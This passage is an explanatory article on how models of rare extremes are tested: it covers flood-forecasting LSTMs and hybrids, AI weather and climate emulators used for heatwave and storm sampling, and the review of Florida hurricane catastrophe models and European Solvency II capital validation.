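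The LSTM's ceiling in this test was 83.9 mm a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9 mm. In a group of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better than the LSTM on floods rarer than 100 years. Seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors there had floods above the LSTM's ceiling. The LSTM tended to do better in the dry centre of the country, where intense rain often runs straight off the surface, whereas HBV sends all water through its slower buckets.

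### Why the studies disagree

The conclusions are compatible because the studies measured different things. Frame and colleagues asked which model had the smallest error across many real floods. Nearly four-fifths of the flood years in their test had return periods between 5 and 25 years, and fewer than 100 had return periods above 100 years, so most of the floods were probably well below the ceiling. In the comparison by Kratzert and colleagues, only 10 of almost two million daily flows exceeded the joint network's ceiling, which is too few to affect an average much, even if they include the worst floods in the data.

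The withheld floods were also extreme only for their own catchment. The LSTM trained on all the catchments together, so the test allowed translocation from wetter ones, as the tests on local weather records did. Baste and colleagues instead focused on the catchments with the most runoff, where a network has no wetter examples to learn from and the ceiling matters most.

Withholding floods from training also makes a test harsher because it removes the data that would have raised the model's ceiling. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues stress that nobody would train a working flood model this way. The Swiss experiment kept every flood in the training data, but it used a smaller network and fewer catchments than the American experiments, which probably lowered its ceiling.

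Frame and colleagues' result also depends on the models they compared the LSTM with, which were older and had large errors of their own. Doing better than those models on withheld floods is useful evidence for someone choosing a forecasting system, but it gives little assurance to an engineer designing a dam for the 1,000-year flood, which may lie above the LSTM's ceiling.

### A hybrid model for the whole United States

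Newer evidence favours hybrids more clearly. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that simulates hourly flow in more than 800,000 stretches of river. Neural networks estimate the parameters of HBV and of a second set of equations that simulates how water moves down the river network. The team also added the fast route that HBV lacks for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it.

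At 2,831 gauges in 2009–2018, the hybrid had a median hourly NSE of 0.683, against 0.461 for the current National Water Model. The comparison with a leading hourly LSTM used a smaller set of catchments, and the hybrid was trained on the same years as the LSTM. Overall, the two performed about equally well, with a median NSE of 0.710 for the hybrid and 0.726 for the LSTM. For floods rarer than 100 years, the LSTM's typical error in peak height was 59.4%, and the hybrid's was 34% lower, at about 39%. The typical error in peak timing was 5.5 hours for the LSTM and 3 hours for the hybrid.

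The fast route for surface runoff barely changed the standard overall score, which was 0.706 without it, but it reduced errors for floods of every return period. The hybrid's advantage therefore depended on including the right physical process, and someone checking only the overall score would not have noticed that the process was missing.

The developers tested their own model, and their comparison with the LSTM was not fully controlled. The two models used different weather data, so some of the hybrid's advantage may come from better rainfall estimates. Its error of 39% is also still large for a flood warning. The team reports that the hybrid captured 33% more floods rarer than once in 50 years than the National Water Model did, counting a flood as captured if the predicted peak was within 20% and 3 hours of the real one. That count covers only floods that at least one of the models captured,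 so it doesn't show how many floods all of them missed. The team also did not withhold large floods from training, so the test shows skill on rare floods but doesn't isolate the model's ability to predict floods beyond its training data.

### Physics tests with invented weather

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of synthetic inputs with a benchmark of 37 tests. Each test generates artificial weather, runs a model on it and checks whether the output obeys a physical law, so no observed flood is needed for comparison. Li, Li and colleagues ran 32 models, most of them built by other groups.

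One test multiplies the largest storm in the weather sequence by up to ten. To pass, a model must turn at least 10% of the added rain into runoff, which is a lenient requirement for a catchment whose soil holds only 320 mm. Li and colleagues ran the test on a publicly released LSTM from the same line of models as Google's global flood-forecasting system. Of 526 mm of added rain, only 35 mm, or 7%, ran off. In a simple model that conserves water exactly, the share was between 56% and 100%. The LSTM was trained on far more varied data than the network Baste and colleagues studied, but its predictions flatten in the same way. Li and colleagues didn't calculate its ceiling.

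The LSTM failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. In one, adding a 120 mm storm lowered the predicted flow on a later day. A hybrid from the same family as Yang and colleagues' model passed the extreme-rain test but failed six others. In one test, it produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain. Five versions of a network designed to conserve water did so almost perfectly, but each failed two to six other tests. Overall, AI-based models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them, and process-based models passed 76%.

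The tests use an invented catchment and don't supply all the inputs the LSTM needs, so the team derived the missing ones from the artificial weather or filled in averages. The failures were therefore found in the released network with these substitute inputs, not in the full forecasting system. Some may be due to an odd combination of inputs rather than to heavy rain itself. Even a model that satisfies every law tested can predict a real river badly.

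Li and colleagues also checked whether their extreme-rain test could detect a ceiling. They built a model that never predicts more than 25 mm of runoff a day and ran it on ten randomly generated weather sequences. The model failed the test on six and passed on four, so a test with one sequence would have missed the ceiling 40% of the time. The benchmark uses three sequences and requires a model to pass on all of them. Of the 120 possible sets of three from these ten sequences, 116 would have detected the ceiling.

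## Simulated ensembles used to estimate how often unseen extremes occur

A flood model predicts the river flow that follows a given storm, but a dam designer also needs to know how often such storms occur. One way to estimate this is to simulate many years of weather and count the storms, much as insurers do with catalogues of simulated hurricanes. A 70-year record will probably contain no 1,000-year heatwave, but a simulation of 100,000 summers would contain about 100.

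Detailed physics-based climate models are too slow to produce the very large samples needed to estimate how often unseen extremes occur. Emulators, machine-learning models trained to reproduce the behaviour of the atmosphere or of a simulator, can run thousands of times faster, which makes such samples feasible. However, the resulting estimates are for the emulator's climate, which may differ from the real one.

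### Sampling error and model error

Sampling error comes from counting too few events. If an event has probability p in each of N simulated years, the expected count is Np, and the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). That is 32% for 10 events and 3% for 1,000. Model error is the difference between the probability in the emulator's climate and the real probability, and simulating more years does not change it.

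Suppose the temperature of the hottest week of summer follows a bell curve, and an emulator gets the average right but makes the standard deviation 10% too small. The table shows how often the emulator would produce events of a given true frequency.

| Real return period | Return period in the emulator |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 13 years |
| 100 years | 205 years |
| 1,000 years | 3,400 years |
| 10,000 years | 56,000 years |

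A few decades of observations would hardly reveal the emulator's error at the 10-year level. In 10,000 simulated summers, the emulator would produce about three events at the real 1,000-year level, so its estimate of the return period would be clearly uncertain. In a million summers it would produce about 300, which would narrow the 95% interval to roughly 3,000 to 3,800 years without bringing the estimate closer to 1,000.

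*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* tests an emulator trained on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. PlaSim is fast enough to run 50,000 times, so the team ran both models that many times from the same starting conditions and compared how often week-long heatwaves struck France and the US Midwest. The emulator's temperatures had the wrong average and variability, so its return periods were wrong even for events that occur about once a decade. For France, it matched PlaSim at a return period of about 2,000 years, but only because the two models' return-period curves happened to cross there.

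### Steering a physics-based model towards extremes

The same team found a better use for the emulator. Its long-run statistics were poor, but its forecasts for the coming days and weeks were good enough to show which PlaSim runs were heading towards a heatwave. The method works as follows:

1. Start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July with tiny differences between them. The target is the average temperature of one region in the week from 1 August.
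2. Let the runs diverge for 20 days.
3. From the current state of each run, make 100 emulator forecasts of the target week. Their average is the run's score.
4. Copy runs with high scores and end runs with low ones, keeping the total at 400. Disturb the copies slightly so that they diverge.
5. Continue all the runs in PlaSim for five days, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target week begins.

This selection makes heatwaves far too common among the surviving runs, so the team has to correct for it. Let s be a run's score, measured in standard deviations above the average of all the runs. At the first selection,

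expected number of copies = exp(C × s) / M

where C sets the strength of the selection and M is the average of exp(C × s) over the 400 runs. With the team's value of 1.6 for C, a run one standard deviation above average gets about five times as many copies as an average run. Each copy then counts as M/exp(C × s) of a run. Later selections use the same principle, with a correction for the copying already done.

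Suppose 40 of the 400 runs look promising and the selection replaces each with five copies, each counting as one fifth of a run. If 10 of the copies, and no other runs, end in an extreme heatwave, they count as 2 runs out of 400, a probability of 0.5%. Without copying, the team would have expected only about two such heatwaves.

The emulator only influences which runs the method copies, and PlaSim's equations produce every heatwave in the final count. If the emulator's forecasts are poor, the method copies less useful runs and the estimate has more sampling error. The weights still correct for the copying, so poor forecasts don't introduce the bias that appeared when the emulator simulated the heatwaves itself.

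With 400 runs, the method's estimates matched those from 50,000 direct PlaSim runs up to a return period of 50,000 years. Estimates from an older version, which scored each run by its current temperature, levelled off beyond about 100 years, falsely suggesting an upper limit to the heat. Generalized Pareto curves fitted to 400 direct runs had uncertainty ranges that included the right answer but were up to four times as wide at return periods around 10,000 years.

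For 10,000-year heatwaves, the method produced over 100 times as many events per PlaSim run as direct simulation. For France, the gain in the precision of the probabilities was smaller, peaking at a factor of 25 and falling to 10 for the rarest events. These figures exclude the emulator's computing time. Each selection required 40,000 emulator forecasts, and this emulator was only about ten times faster than PlaSim, so the overall saving in computing time in this test was much smaller. The emulator's share would matter far less with a detailed climate model, which is much slower than PlaSim.

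The return periods also have a narrower meaning than usual. All the runs for a region started from almost the same state on 2 July, and for France the team chose the state that had led to the hottest target week in the 100-year training run. A "1,000-year heatwave" here is a 1-in-1,000 outcome from its region's starting state. An ordinary return period would require many starting states. PlaSim used the same sea temperatures every year, and the team did not test whether PlaSim's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones. Any errors in PlaSim's climate therefore remain in the estimates.

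### 7,424 versions of summer 2023

Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, used an emulator to produce the extremes themselves. They asked how much hotter the summer of 2023, the hottest on record at the time, could have been. For each day from June to August, they made 7,424 forecasts using slightly altered starting states and 29 networks, each trained separately on data ending in 2016. From each ensemble member's ten-day-ahead forecasts, they kept the summer's highest temperature at each place. For comparison, they took 50 such values from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

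The physics-based ensemble missed 5.8% of the observed heat extremes on land, meaning they fell outside the range of its 50 members, while the huge ensemble missed only 0.6%. But a larger ensemble covers a wider range even if its forecasts are no better. If the real weather behaved like one more member, it would be hotter than all 50 members in 1 case out of 51, or 2%, and hotter than all 7,424 in about 0.01%. The physics-based ensemble missed roughly 3 times as many extremes as would be expected on that basis, and the huge ensemble roughly 45 times as many. One summer is a limited test, since a single heatwave affects many places. Still, the huge ensemble seems to have underestimated the probability of the most extreme heat, even though it captured much of what the smaller one missed.

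The team also fitted generalized extreme value curves to the 50 physics-based values and estimated the level that 1 in 1,000 members would exceed. The huge ensemble's level was hotter than the curves' plausible range on about 30% of the land, typically by 1–3 °C, but almost certainly lower than the curves' estimate on more than a third. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the models' averages. When Risser and colleagues compared the 50 physics-based members with 58 members of the AI ensemble, the two distributions differed on most of the land, but aligning the averages removed almost all the differences.

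Comparing the AI ensemble with curves fitted to its own members removes this problem. Curves fitted to the 58 members passed checks of their fit, but their estimates were on average about 0.25 °C lower than the full ensemble's, and as much as 4 °C lower in some places. Their 95% intervals contained the full ensemble's value on 91.7% of the land but were 2.7 °C wide on average. The curves were thus only slightly biased overall, and the huge ensemble's main advantage was its precision.

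The team verified that the emulator's ensemble forecasts were about as skilful as the physics-based ones and that the spread between members matched the typical forecast error. They also compared its high temperatures in Greenland with station records. These checks support the general quality of the forecasts but can't confirm a 1-in-1,000 level. The emulator also receives no information about the land surface, including the dry soil that can intensify a heatwave.

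An AI ensemble may not have a realistic spread. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the starting states of weather models. The differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but slowly in AI models. Larger initial changes grew similarly in both types of model. They traced the difference to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather's one-hour version came closer to the physics-based behaviour than its 24-hour version, but its forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. The huge ensemble gets its spread partly from the differences between its 29 networks.

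Risser and colleagues distinguish temperatures that exceed a season's forecasts from those that exceed the climate record. Every forecast started from the actual weather of summer 2023, so the ensemble shows how much hotter that summer could have been, given the weather patterns that occurred. A temperature above all 50 physics-based members may still be below the local record. The 1-in-1,000 level is also not the temperature expected once in 1,000 years, because other summers would bring other weather patterns. The team says estimating return periods would require more starting dates and longer simulations.

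### Storms generated without Hurricane Harvey in the training data

StormGen, the rainfall generator described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, provides a more direct test of extremes beyond the training data. It takes the first hours of a storm and the properties the user wants it to have, such as duration and peak rainfall, and generates the remaining hours on a 3 km grid. Its developers at Duke University used ten years of rainfall data from southeast Texas.

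The test excluded from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The model then generated 32 continuations for each excluded window. For a typical window, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This is better evidence of extrapolation than a random split would give, because a random split leaves similar extremes in the training set.

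But the developers set StormGen to generate a storm from an "extreme-storm regime", which they had defined from the training data, although they did not give it the withheld storm's duration or intensity. The test therefore shows that StormGen can produce unseen extremes when it is set to generate an extreme storm. It doesn't show that the model could predict an extreme storm from the first hours of rain or estimate how often such storms occur.

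A frequency estimate would also need the share of all storms that belong to the extreme regime. Suppose 30% of the storms in the regime exceed some level and no others do. If 10% of all storms belong to the regime, 3% of all storms exceed the level, but if only 1% belong to it, 0.3% exceed the level. StormGen can help estimate the 30%, but the share of storms in the regime must come from another source, such as the short record the model was meant to supplement.

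The developers also generated 64 versions of Harvey from one hour of rain near the time of landfall. Over two watersheds in Houston, the median version brought 268 mm in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data, and one in ten brought more than about 460 mm. The reference value lay within the range of the 64 versions, but StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet. The developers say its frequencies and magnitudes need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return levels.

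They also report that adding generated storms to a short catalogue covers more of the floods that could occur. However, that experiment added altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output, so the result is not evidence about StormGen. For now, StormGen's storms are more useful for testing how flood defences would cope with a severe storm than for estimating how often one will occur.

### Emulators in a warmer climate

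Planners need to know how often extremes will occur in the coming decades, when the climate will be warmer than in the training data. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tested eight emulators from six groups under common rules (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026, *AIMIP Phase 1*). The rules limited training to ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The emulators then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, using observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The organisers excluded carbon dioxide as an input because it rises steadily, so a model could use it to tell the date and memorise when past events happened.

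Most of the emulators matched the average climate in ERA5 better than a physics-based model did, although that model had not been fitted to ERA5. Some also reproduced the strong warming of 2015–2024, but ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5 clearly underestimated it.

In a harder test, the groups raised sea-surface temperatures everywhere by 2 °C and by 4 °C. No observations exist for such a world, but physics-based models predict that land would warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to this pattern. Land warmed in the two ArchesWeather models, but no more than the sea, and it implausibly cooled in the three emulators that had underestimated recent warming. The historical test thus gave some indication of the worst failures but did not reveal the problem with ArchesWeather.

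NeuralGCM is a hybrid that keeps the physical equations of air movement. DLESyM is a neural network without them and still responded plausibly, so the equations were not essential for a plausible response. However, DLESyM fills its land cells with sea temperatures interpolated from nearby oceans. The test raised those values too, which may have contributed to the warming it simulated over land.

Better training may fix some of the failures. An earlier version of ACE2.1-ERA5 reproduced the warming trend when carbon dioxide was an input. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that masking input variables, combined with removing the global average, helps a newer version generalise to unfamiliar climates.

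How often an emulator produces extremes depends on the spread of its climate as well as the average. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) compared five AIMIP emulators with five physics-based models over 1979–2014. Runs of the same emulator differed less from one another than runs of the same physics-based model. For monthly land temperature, the variance was 2.37 K² in the emulators and 2.84 K² in the physics-based models, a difference of about 9% in standard deviation. After removing each model's average, the team also found that the threshold for the hottest 1% of months was more than 1 °C lower in the emulators.

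The physics-based models are an imperfect standard, though. The emulators' monthly temperatures varied slightly less than ERA5's, while those of the physics-based models varied more, by a larger margin. Most of the gap in the hottest months came from differences in how the models responded to the seasons and sea temperatures, so it is weak evidence about week-long heatwaves.

When the sea was 2 °C warmer, the variance between the emulators' average land temperatures rose from 0.73 to 1.42 K². The size of this increase is uncertain. When Landsberg and colleagues resampled the years and left out one model at a time, the second figure ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 K². The emulators' closer agreement in the present climate is weak evidence that they are right, because all of them learned from the same reanalysis.

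A large ensemble can make a biased response to warming look well established. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, simulated the storm that contributed to the spillway accident at California's Oroville Dam in February 2017. They compared versions with pre-industrial, present and late-21st-century temperatures. The difference between the pre-industrial and present storms was statistically significant with more than 500 AI members, but not with just over 20 physics-based members. Yet the AI models tended to show a weaker effect of warming than the physics-based model, especially in the future climate. The significance test accounts for the number of members, but not for an emulator responding too weakly to warming.

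Researchers could train emulators on physics-based simulations of warmer climates, which would bring those climates inside the training range, and then test them on withheld simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests show whether an emulator matches the simulator, not whether it matches the Earth. Nobody can check physics-based models against a climate that has not yet occurred either, and their estimates of how much the planet will warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide still differ.

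## How hurricane loss models are checked

Climate simulations can show how often extreme weather occurs, but insurers also need to know what it will cost. They estimate rare hurricane losses with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of storms and the damage each would do to insured buildings. Few insurers relied on such models before Hurricane Andrew struck the coast south of Miami on 24 August 1992.

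### Hurricane Andrew

Until then, insurers mostly judged hurricane risk from past claims. The actuarial literature suggested estimating windstorm losses from 30 years of claims. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, based prices largely on each client's share of the market, according to Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). The costliest hurricane for insurers had been Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989 and cost them about $4 billion.

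When Andrew made landfall, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), a small modelling company that is now part of Verisk, told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. In Insurance Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, the modeller who released the figure recalls how underwriters reacted. One at Lloyd's of London saw only "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" in the storm's path. Another reasoned that Andrew had to cost less than Hugo, because Hugo had hit Charleston and Andrew had missed Miami. In September 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* still gave an estimate of $7.8 billion.

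The final figure was about $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) reports that at least 11 insurers became insolvent, though an industry institute counted at least 16. The insolvencies left nearly 25,000 claims unpaid, worth $500 million in total (PropertyCasualty360, 2007).

In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992), AIR's founder, Karen Clark, argued three months after the storm that the loss should have surprised nobody. She pointed out that Andrew's strongest winds were nearly identical to Hugo's, but the Miami area had almost four times as many people as Charleston. Florida had also seen few hurricanes in the previous 20 years, while its coastal population had grown quickly. The claims history therefore came from a quiet period and a coast with fewer buildings, and any curve fitted to it would have projected those conditions into the future.

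A simulation avoids the problem with the buildings by treating them separately from the storm. It can place a hurricane of Hugo's strength over Miami and calculate the damage to the houses there now. The American Academy of Actuaries (2001) described a general move from long claims histories to models applied to current or expected property.

Andrew tested only part of AIR's model. The $13 billion loss estimate was for a storm whose position and strength were already known. It was about 16% too low, far closer than the underwriters' guesses, but it gave no information about how often such storms strike. The model had also put the loss from a major hurricane hitting Miami itself at more than $30 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Andrew passed south of the city, so it didn't test that figure.

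### From simulated storms to a loss curve

Florida created a panel of experts in 1995 to review the models that insurers use to set the price of home insurance. The panel's latest rules, in the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), describe a model as a chain of parts, each of which uses the output of the one before:

1. The event catalogue contains thousands of simulated years of hurricanes. For each storm, the model draws a landfall point, track, central pressure, size and forward speed from distributions that modellers fitted to past hurricanes.
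2. The wind field gives the strongest wind at each insured address. It accounts for the weakening of the storm over land and for the drag of trees and buildings.
3. Damage functions convert the wind speed into the average share of a building's value that the storm destroys. They depend on features such as the building's material, height and year of construction.
4. The insurance terms convert damage into claims by applying each policy's deductible (the part of the loss the owner bears) and limit.

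Suppose a house is insured for $400,000 with an $8,000 deductible. If the wind destroys 10% of its value, the damage is $40,000 and the insurer pays $32,000. If it destroys 20%, the insurer pays $72,000, which is 2.25 times as much. A moderate error in the wind or damage calculation can therefore become a larger error in the claims.

The model adds up the claims for each simulated year. The yearly probability of exceeding a loss L is then

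P(L) = (number of simulated years with a loss above L) / (number of simulated years)

In a catalogue of 10,000 years, the 200-year loss is roughly the 50th largest yearly total. Plotting P(L) against L gives the exceedance curve, which insurers use to decide how much reinsurance to buy and how much capital to hold. The Florida Commission asks for one version based on the total loss in each year and another based on the largest single storm. The two can differ considerably because Florida had two or more hurricane landfalls in 20 of the 125 years in the Commission's reference record.

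A 10,000-year catalogue contains no more evidence about how often storms strike than the record it is built from. The reference record has 75 Florida landfalls in 125 years, of which only three were Category 5, the strongest class. If such storms strike independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from one every 200 years to one every 14. The model needs a rate for each stretch of coast, even southwest Florida, which had no Category 5 landfalls. The rule of three puts the upper bound there at about 2.4% a year, or once in 42 years.

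The classification of past storms is also uncertain. In 1992, Clark put Andrew in Category 4 and criticised the press for calling it a Category 5 storm. The US National Hurricane Center moved it up to Category 5 ten years later. If Andrew had stayed in Category 4, the record would contain two Category 5 landfalls instead of three, and their estimated rate would be a third lower.

### Testing the parts

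Florida insurers may not adjust the results of an accepted model when they apply to change their prices, so the Commission's review directly affects these applications. The Commission revises its standards every two years. It adopted the latest in October 2025 and scheduled the first reviews under them for early 2027. Models from six organisations met the previous standards.

The Commission requires the fitted distributions to agree statistically with past storms. A simple example is the number of landfalls per year, which averages 0.6. A Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, predicts the following numbers of years in a 125-year record:

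| Landfalls in a year | Poisson prediction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 74 |
| One | 41 | 31 |
| Two | 12 | 16 |
| Three or more | 3 | 4 |

Chance could explain the differences, so a Poisson model would pass an ordinary test of fit. But a distribution that lets hurricanes cluster in certain years would pass too, and it would produce more years with several landfalls and larger losses in the worst years. As with the curves fitted to heat in the Pacific Northwest, models that fit the record well can still give different extremes.

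Modellers have to compare simulated winds with measurements from several Florida hurricanes, including Charley, Wilma, Irma and Michael. Other tests don't need observations of extremes. With everything else held constant, simulated winds must weaken as the surface becomes rougher, and the difference in wind between a storm's two sides must grow as the storm moves faster. Like the tests of flood models with invented weather, these tests can reveal implausible behaviour but can't confirm the predicted values.

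Damage functions must combine insurance claims with engineering analysis, and modellers must support that analysis with laboratory tests, field tests or inspections after storms. The engineering analysis matters most at the highest wind speeds, where there are few claims.

The Commission also prohibits modellers from using an error in one part of a model to cancel an error in another, because the errors may not cancel in stronger storms. Suppose true damage is 5% of a building's value at 100 mph, 8% at 110 mph, 70% at 160 mph and 80% at 176 mph. A model overestimates all winds by 10%, and its developers multiply all damage by 5/8 to match claims from past storms with 100 mph winds. The model then reproduces those claims exactly, but in a storm with 160 mph winds it calculates 176 mph and predicts damage of 50% instead of 70%. Testing each part separately can reveal the mistake before such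 a storm occurs.

### Replaying past storms

A replay tests the parts together. The modeller enters the track, pressure and size of a real hurricane, runs the model on the policies in force at the time, and compares the result with the claims insurers received. The Commission requires unbiased estimates across a sufficient set of past storms, with data from more than two insurers, including Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. The comparison must include Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), plus Helene and Milton (both 2024) if the data are available. Modellers must use winds from their own model rather than a published reconstruction, so the comparison tests the wind field as well as the damage functions.

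This is a demanding test of a model's loss estimate for a given storm. Like AIR's estimate for Andrew, it doesn't test storm frequency, because the modeller has supplied the storm. The test is weaker if the modeller also used the same claims to develop the damage functions.

The Commission checks frequency by asking modellers to run all the storms in their historical set over present-day property and calculate the average yearly loss. They then compare this with the average from the simulated catalogue and report a 95% confidence interval for the difference. This test uses the long storm record without relying on old claims, which involve outdated buildings. But both averages come from the same wind and damage calculations, so an error in either calculation can affect both averages and go unnoticed.

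The comparison also depends on how the model was built. The Commission states that modellers use the same historical set for both calibration and validation. A model fitted to 125 years of storms should reproduce their average, and a match is weak evidence of how well it would model a storm outside that record.

### Which inputs matter in the strongest storms

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's results depend on its uncertain inputs. Modellers must vary the inputs together, because changing one at a time misses interactions between them. In the Commission's standard exercise, they run the model on 100 random combinations of inputs for each of three hurricane categories. A separate calculation estimates how much the variance of the loss would fall, on average, if one input were known exactly.

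The table shows results from a demonstration that members of the Commission's review team published in 2001. The Commission still uses it as an illustration. The table leaves out two inputs that contributed less than 2% each.

| Input | Category 1 | Category 3 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre to the strongest winds | 16.9% | 43.7% | 88.7% |
| Shape of the wind profile | 37.6% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
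| Conversion from upper-level to surface wind | 15.0% | 15.7% | 12.8% |
| Central pressure | 14.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% |

In the strongest hurricanes, nearly all of the uncertainty came from the size of the storm's core, while the main source of uncertainty in weak hurricanes contributed almost nothing. Good results for many weak hurricanes would therefore give little assurance about core size, the input that matters most for the rarest losses, and the record contains only three Category 5 landfalls to learn from. Commercial models may give different percentages for each source.

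The exercise varies the inputs that a model already has, so it can't reveal a missing process. The 2025 standards require it only of new modellers and those that have changed their wind field in a way that could affect the results. From 2027, every modeller will have to submit it at least once every two revisions of the standards.

### Outside review

The companies that build these models compete with one another, so they keep much of the detail secret. Florida therefore sends its own experts to inspect the models. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025) records a five-day visit in March and April 2025, and its *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025) records a three-day visit in May to review the state's public model. Reviewers can examine code, data and unpublished test results. The Commission then discusses trade secrets in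 a closed meeting and votes on each standard in public.

Reviewers have much better access than an outside researcher would, but the public can't check everything the reviewers see. For example, modellers may keep the comparison with Citizens' claims secret. The Commission also depends on having members with the right expertise. On 1 November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems, though the visiting team still had specialists in all three fields.

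A model that passes is officially "accurate and reliable", but the Commission defines both words narrowly. An accurate model is one that meets the Commission's standards, and a reliable model gives statistically similar results on repeated use "without inherent or known bias". A model whose 200-year loss is badly wrong could satisfy both definitions if nobody had discovered the error.

### The European rule for a 200-year loss

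Florida reviews the whole loss curve, whereas European law sets capital at one point on it. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, required capital is meant to cover a 200-year loss, which the Risk.net chapter *The Calibration Standards* expresses as the value-at-risk of an insurer's own funds at 99.5% over one year. The target covers an insurer's combined risks, from hurricanes to falling share prices, so a catastrophe model supplies only part of the calculation.

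Insurers may calculate this capital with an internal model that their supervisor has approved. The main requirements for checking it are:

- The methods must rest on "adequate, applicable and relevant" actuarial and statistical techniques, under the directive's *Statistical quality standards*.
- Where practicable, insurers must derive the capital directly from the probability distribution that the model produces, under its *Calibration standards*.
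- Insurers must regularly monitor the model's performance, review whether its design is still appropriate and test its results against experience. They must also have a statistical process for showing supervisors that the resulting capital is appropriate (EIOPA's *Validation standards*, from the EU's insurance authority, gives the text).
- The tests against experience must take place at least once a year, as far as data are reasonably available. They must cover individual outputs as well as totals, and insurers must find the reason for any significant divergence, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015).

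The UK's insurance supervisor, the PRA, sets out the British version in *Validation Standards*, which also explicitly requires firms to test how sensitive the results are to key assumptions and to assess whether the data are accurate, complete and appropriate.

These rules require insurers to compare the model with whatever experience they have. Most of that experience comes from ordinary years, which can reveal errors in the middle of the distribution. Losses at the 99.5% level are far beyond what an insurer will normally have experienced, so the model's estimate there has to be justified mainly by tests of its parts and assumptions.

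### What 50 years without an exceedance can show

The most direct test of a 200-year loss estimate is to count how often actual losses exceed it over time. If the estimate is correct and years are independent, the chance of no exceedance in 50 years is 0.995 to the power of 50, or 78%. If it is really a 50-year loss, exceeded four times as often as claimed, the chance is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%. Fifty years without an exceedance is therefore only about twice as likely under the correct estimate as under the wrong one.

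| Years without an exceedance | Probability if it is a 200-year level | Probability if it is a 50-year level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 78% | 36% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 61% | 13% | 4.6 |
| 200 | 37% | 2% | 21 |

If a level is equally likely beforehand to be a 200-year or a 50-year level, 50 years without an exceedance raise the probability that it is a 200-year level from 50% to only 68%. A single exceedance wouldn't settle the question either. The chance of exactly one in 50 years is 20% for a 200-year level and 37% for a 50-year level, so it favours the 50-year level by about two to one.

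No model stays the same for 50 years, either. Verisk's hurricane model has met 21 successive sets of Florida standards since 1996. A modeller can run the current version on earlier years, but its developers already knew what happened in those years.

Pooling results across regions could provide a stronger test. Over 50 years in 20 regions, losses would exceed a correct 200-year level about 5 times in total on average. If the model's 200-year level were really a 50-year level, they would exceed it about 20 times. But the regions would have to be independent. A hundred insurers in Florida would not count as a hundred tests, because one hurricane can hit them all. Even a good overall count could hide a serious error in one region, since each has its own storms, buildings and models.

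### Agreement between models

Insurers often compare several catastrophe models. Similar 200-year loss estimates from six teams are not six separate pieces of evidence if their models would make the same mistakes.

Florida's hurricane modellers start from the same reference record of hurricanes, justify their methods from the same scientific literature, and compare their results with claims from some of the same storms. The Commission also requires them to explain any departure from the observed hurricane frequencies. This guards against arbitrary choices, but it also pulls the models towards a record that may be unrepresentative. If the past 125 years happened to bring unusually few strong storms to southwest Florida, all the models could underestimate the risk there.

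Suppose six models each have a typical error of 40% in their 200-year loss. If the errors were independent, averaging the models would reduce the typical error to 16%. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would reduce it only to 37%. The six estimates would still typically differ from their average by about 16%, because the shared error moves them all in the same direction. Their spread would therefore be less than half of the actual uncertainty.

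Agreement between models is some evidence that a result doesn't come from a coding error or an eccentric assumption in one of them. Disagreement is often more informative. If two models give very different losses for the same property, at least one must be wrong, and comparing their parts may show where the error is. A comparison is more informative when the models rely on different evidence, such as physics-based simulations of storms or geological traces of disasters that predate the records.

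A mistake in one company's models could leave many insurers short of capital after the same storm. *A Sharper View of U.S. Tropical Cyclone Risk* (Borman and O'Donnell, 2026) cites figures from Bermuda's regulator showing that 63.3% of the larger insurers that reported to it rely on Verisk's models. Borman and O'Donnell work for Verisk and present the figure as a sign of the company's importance.

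### Losses outside the model

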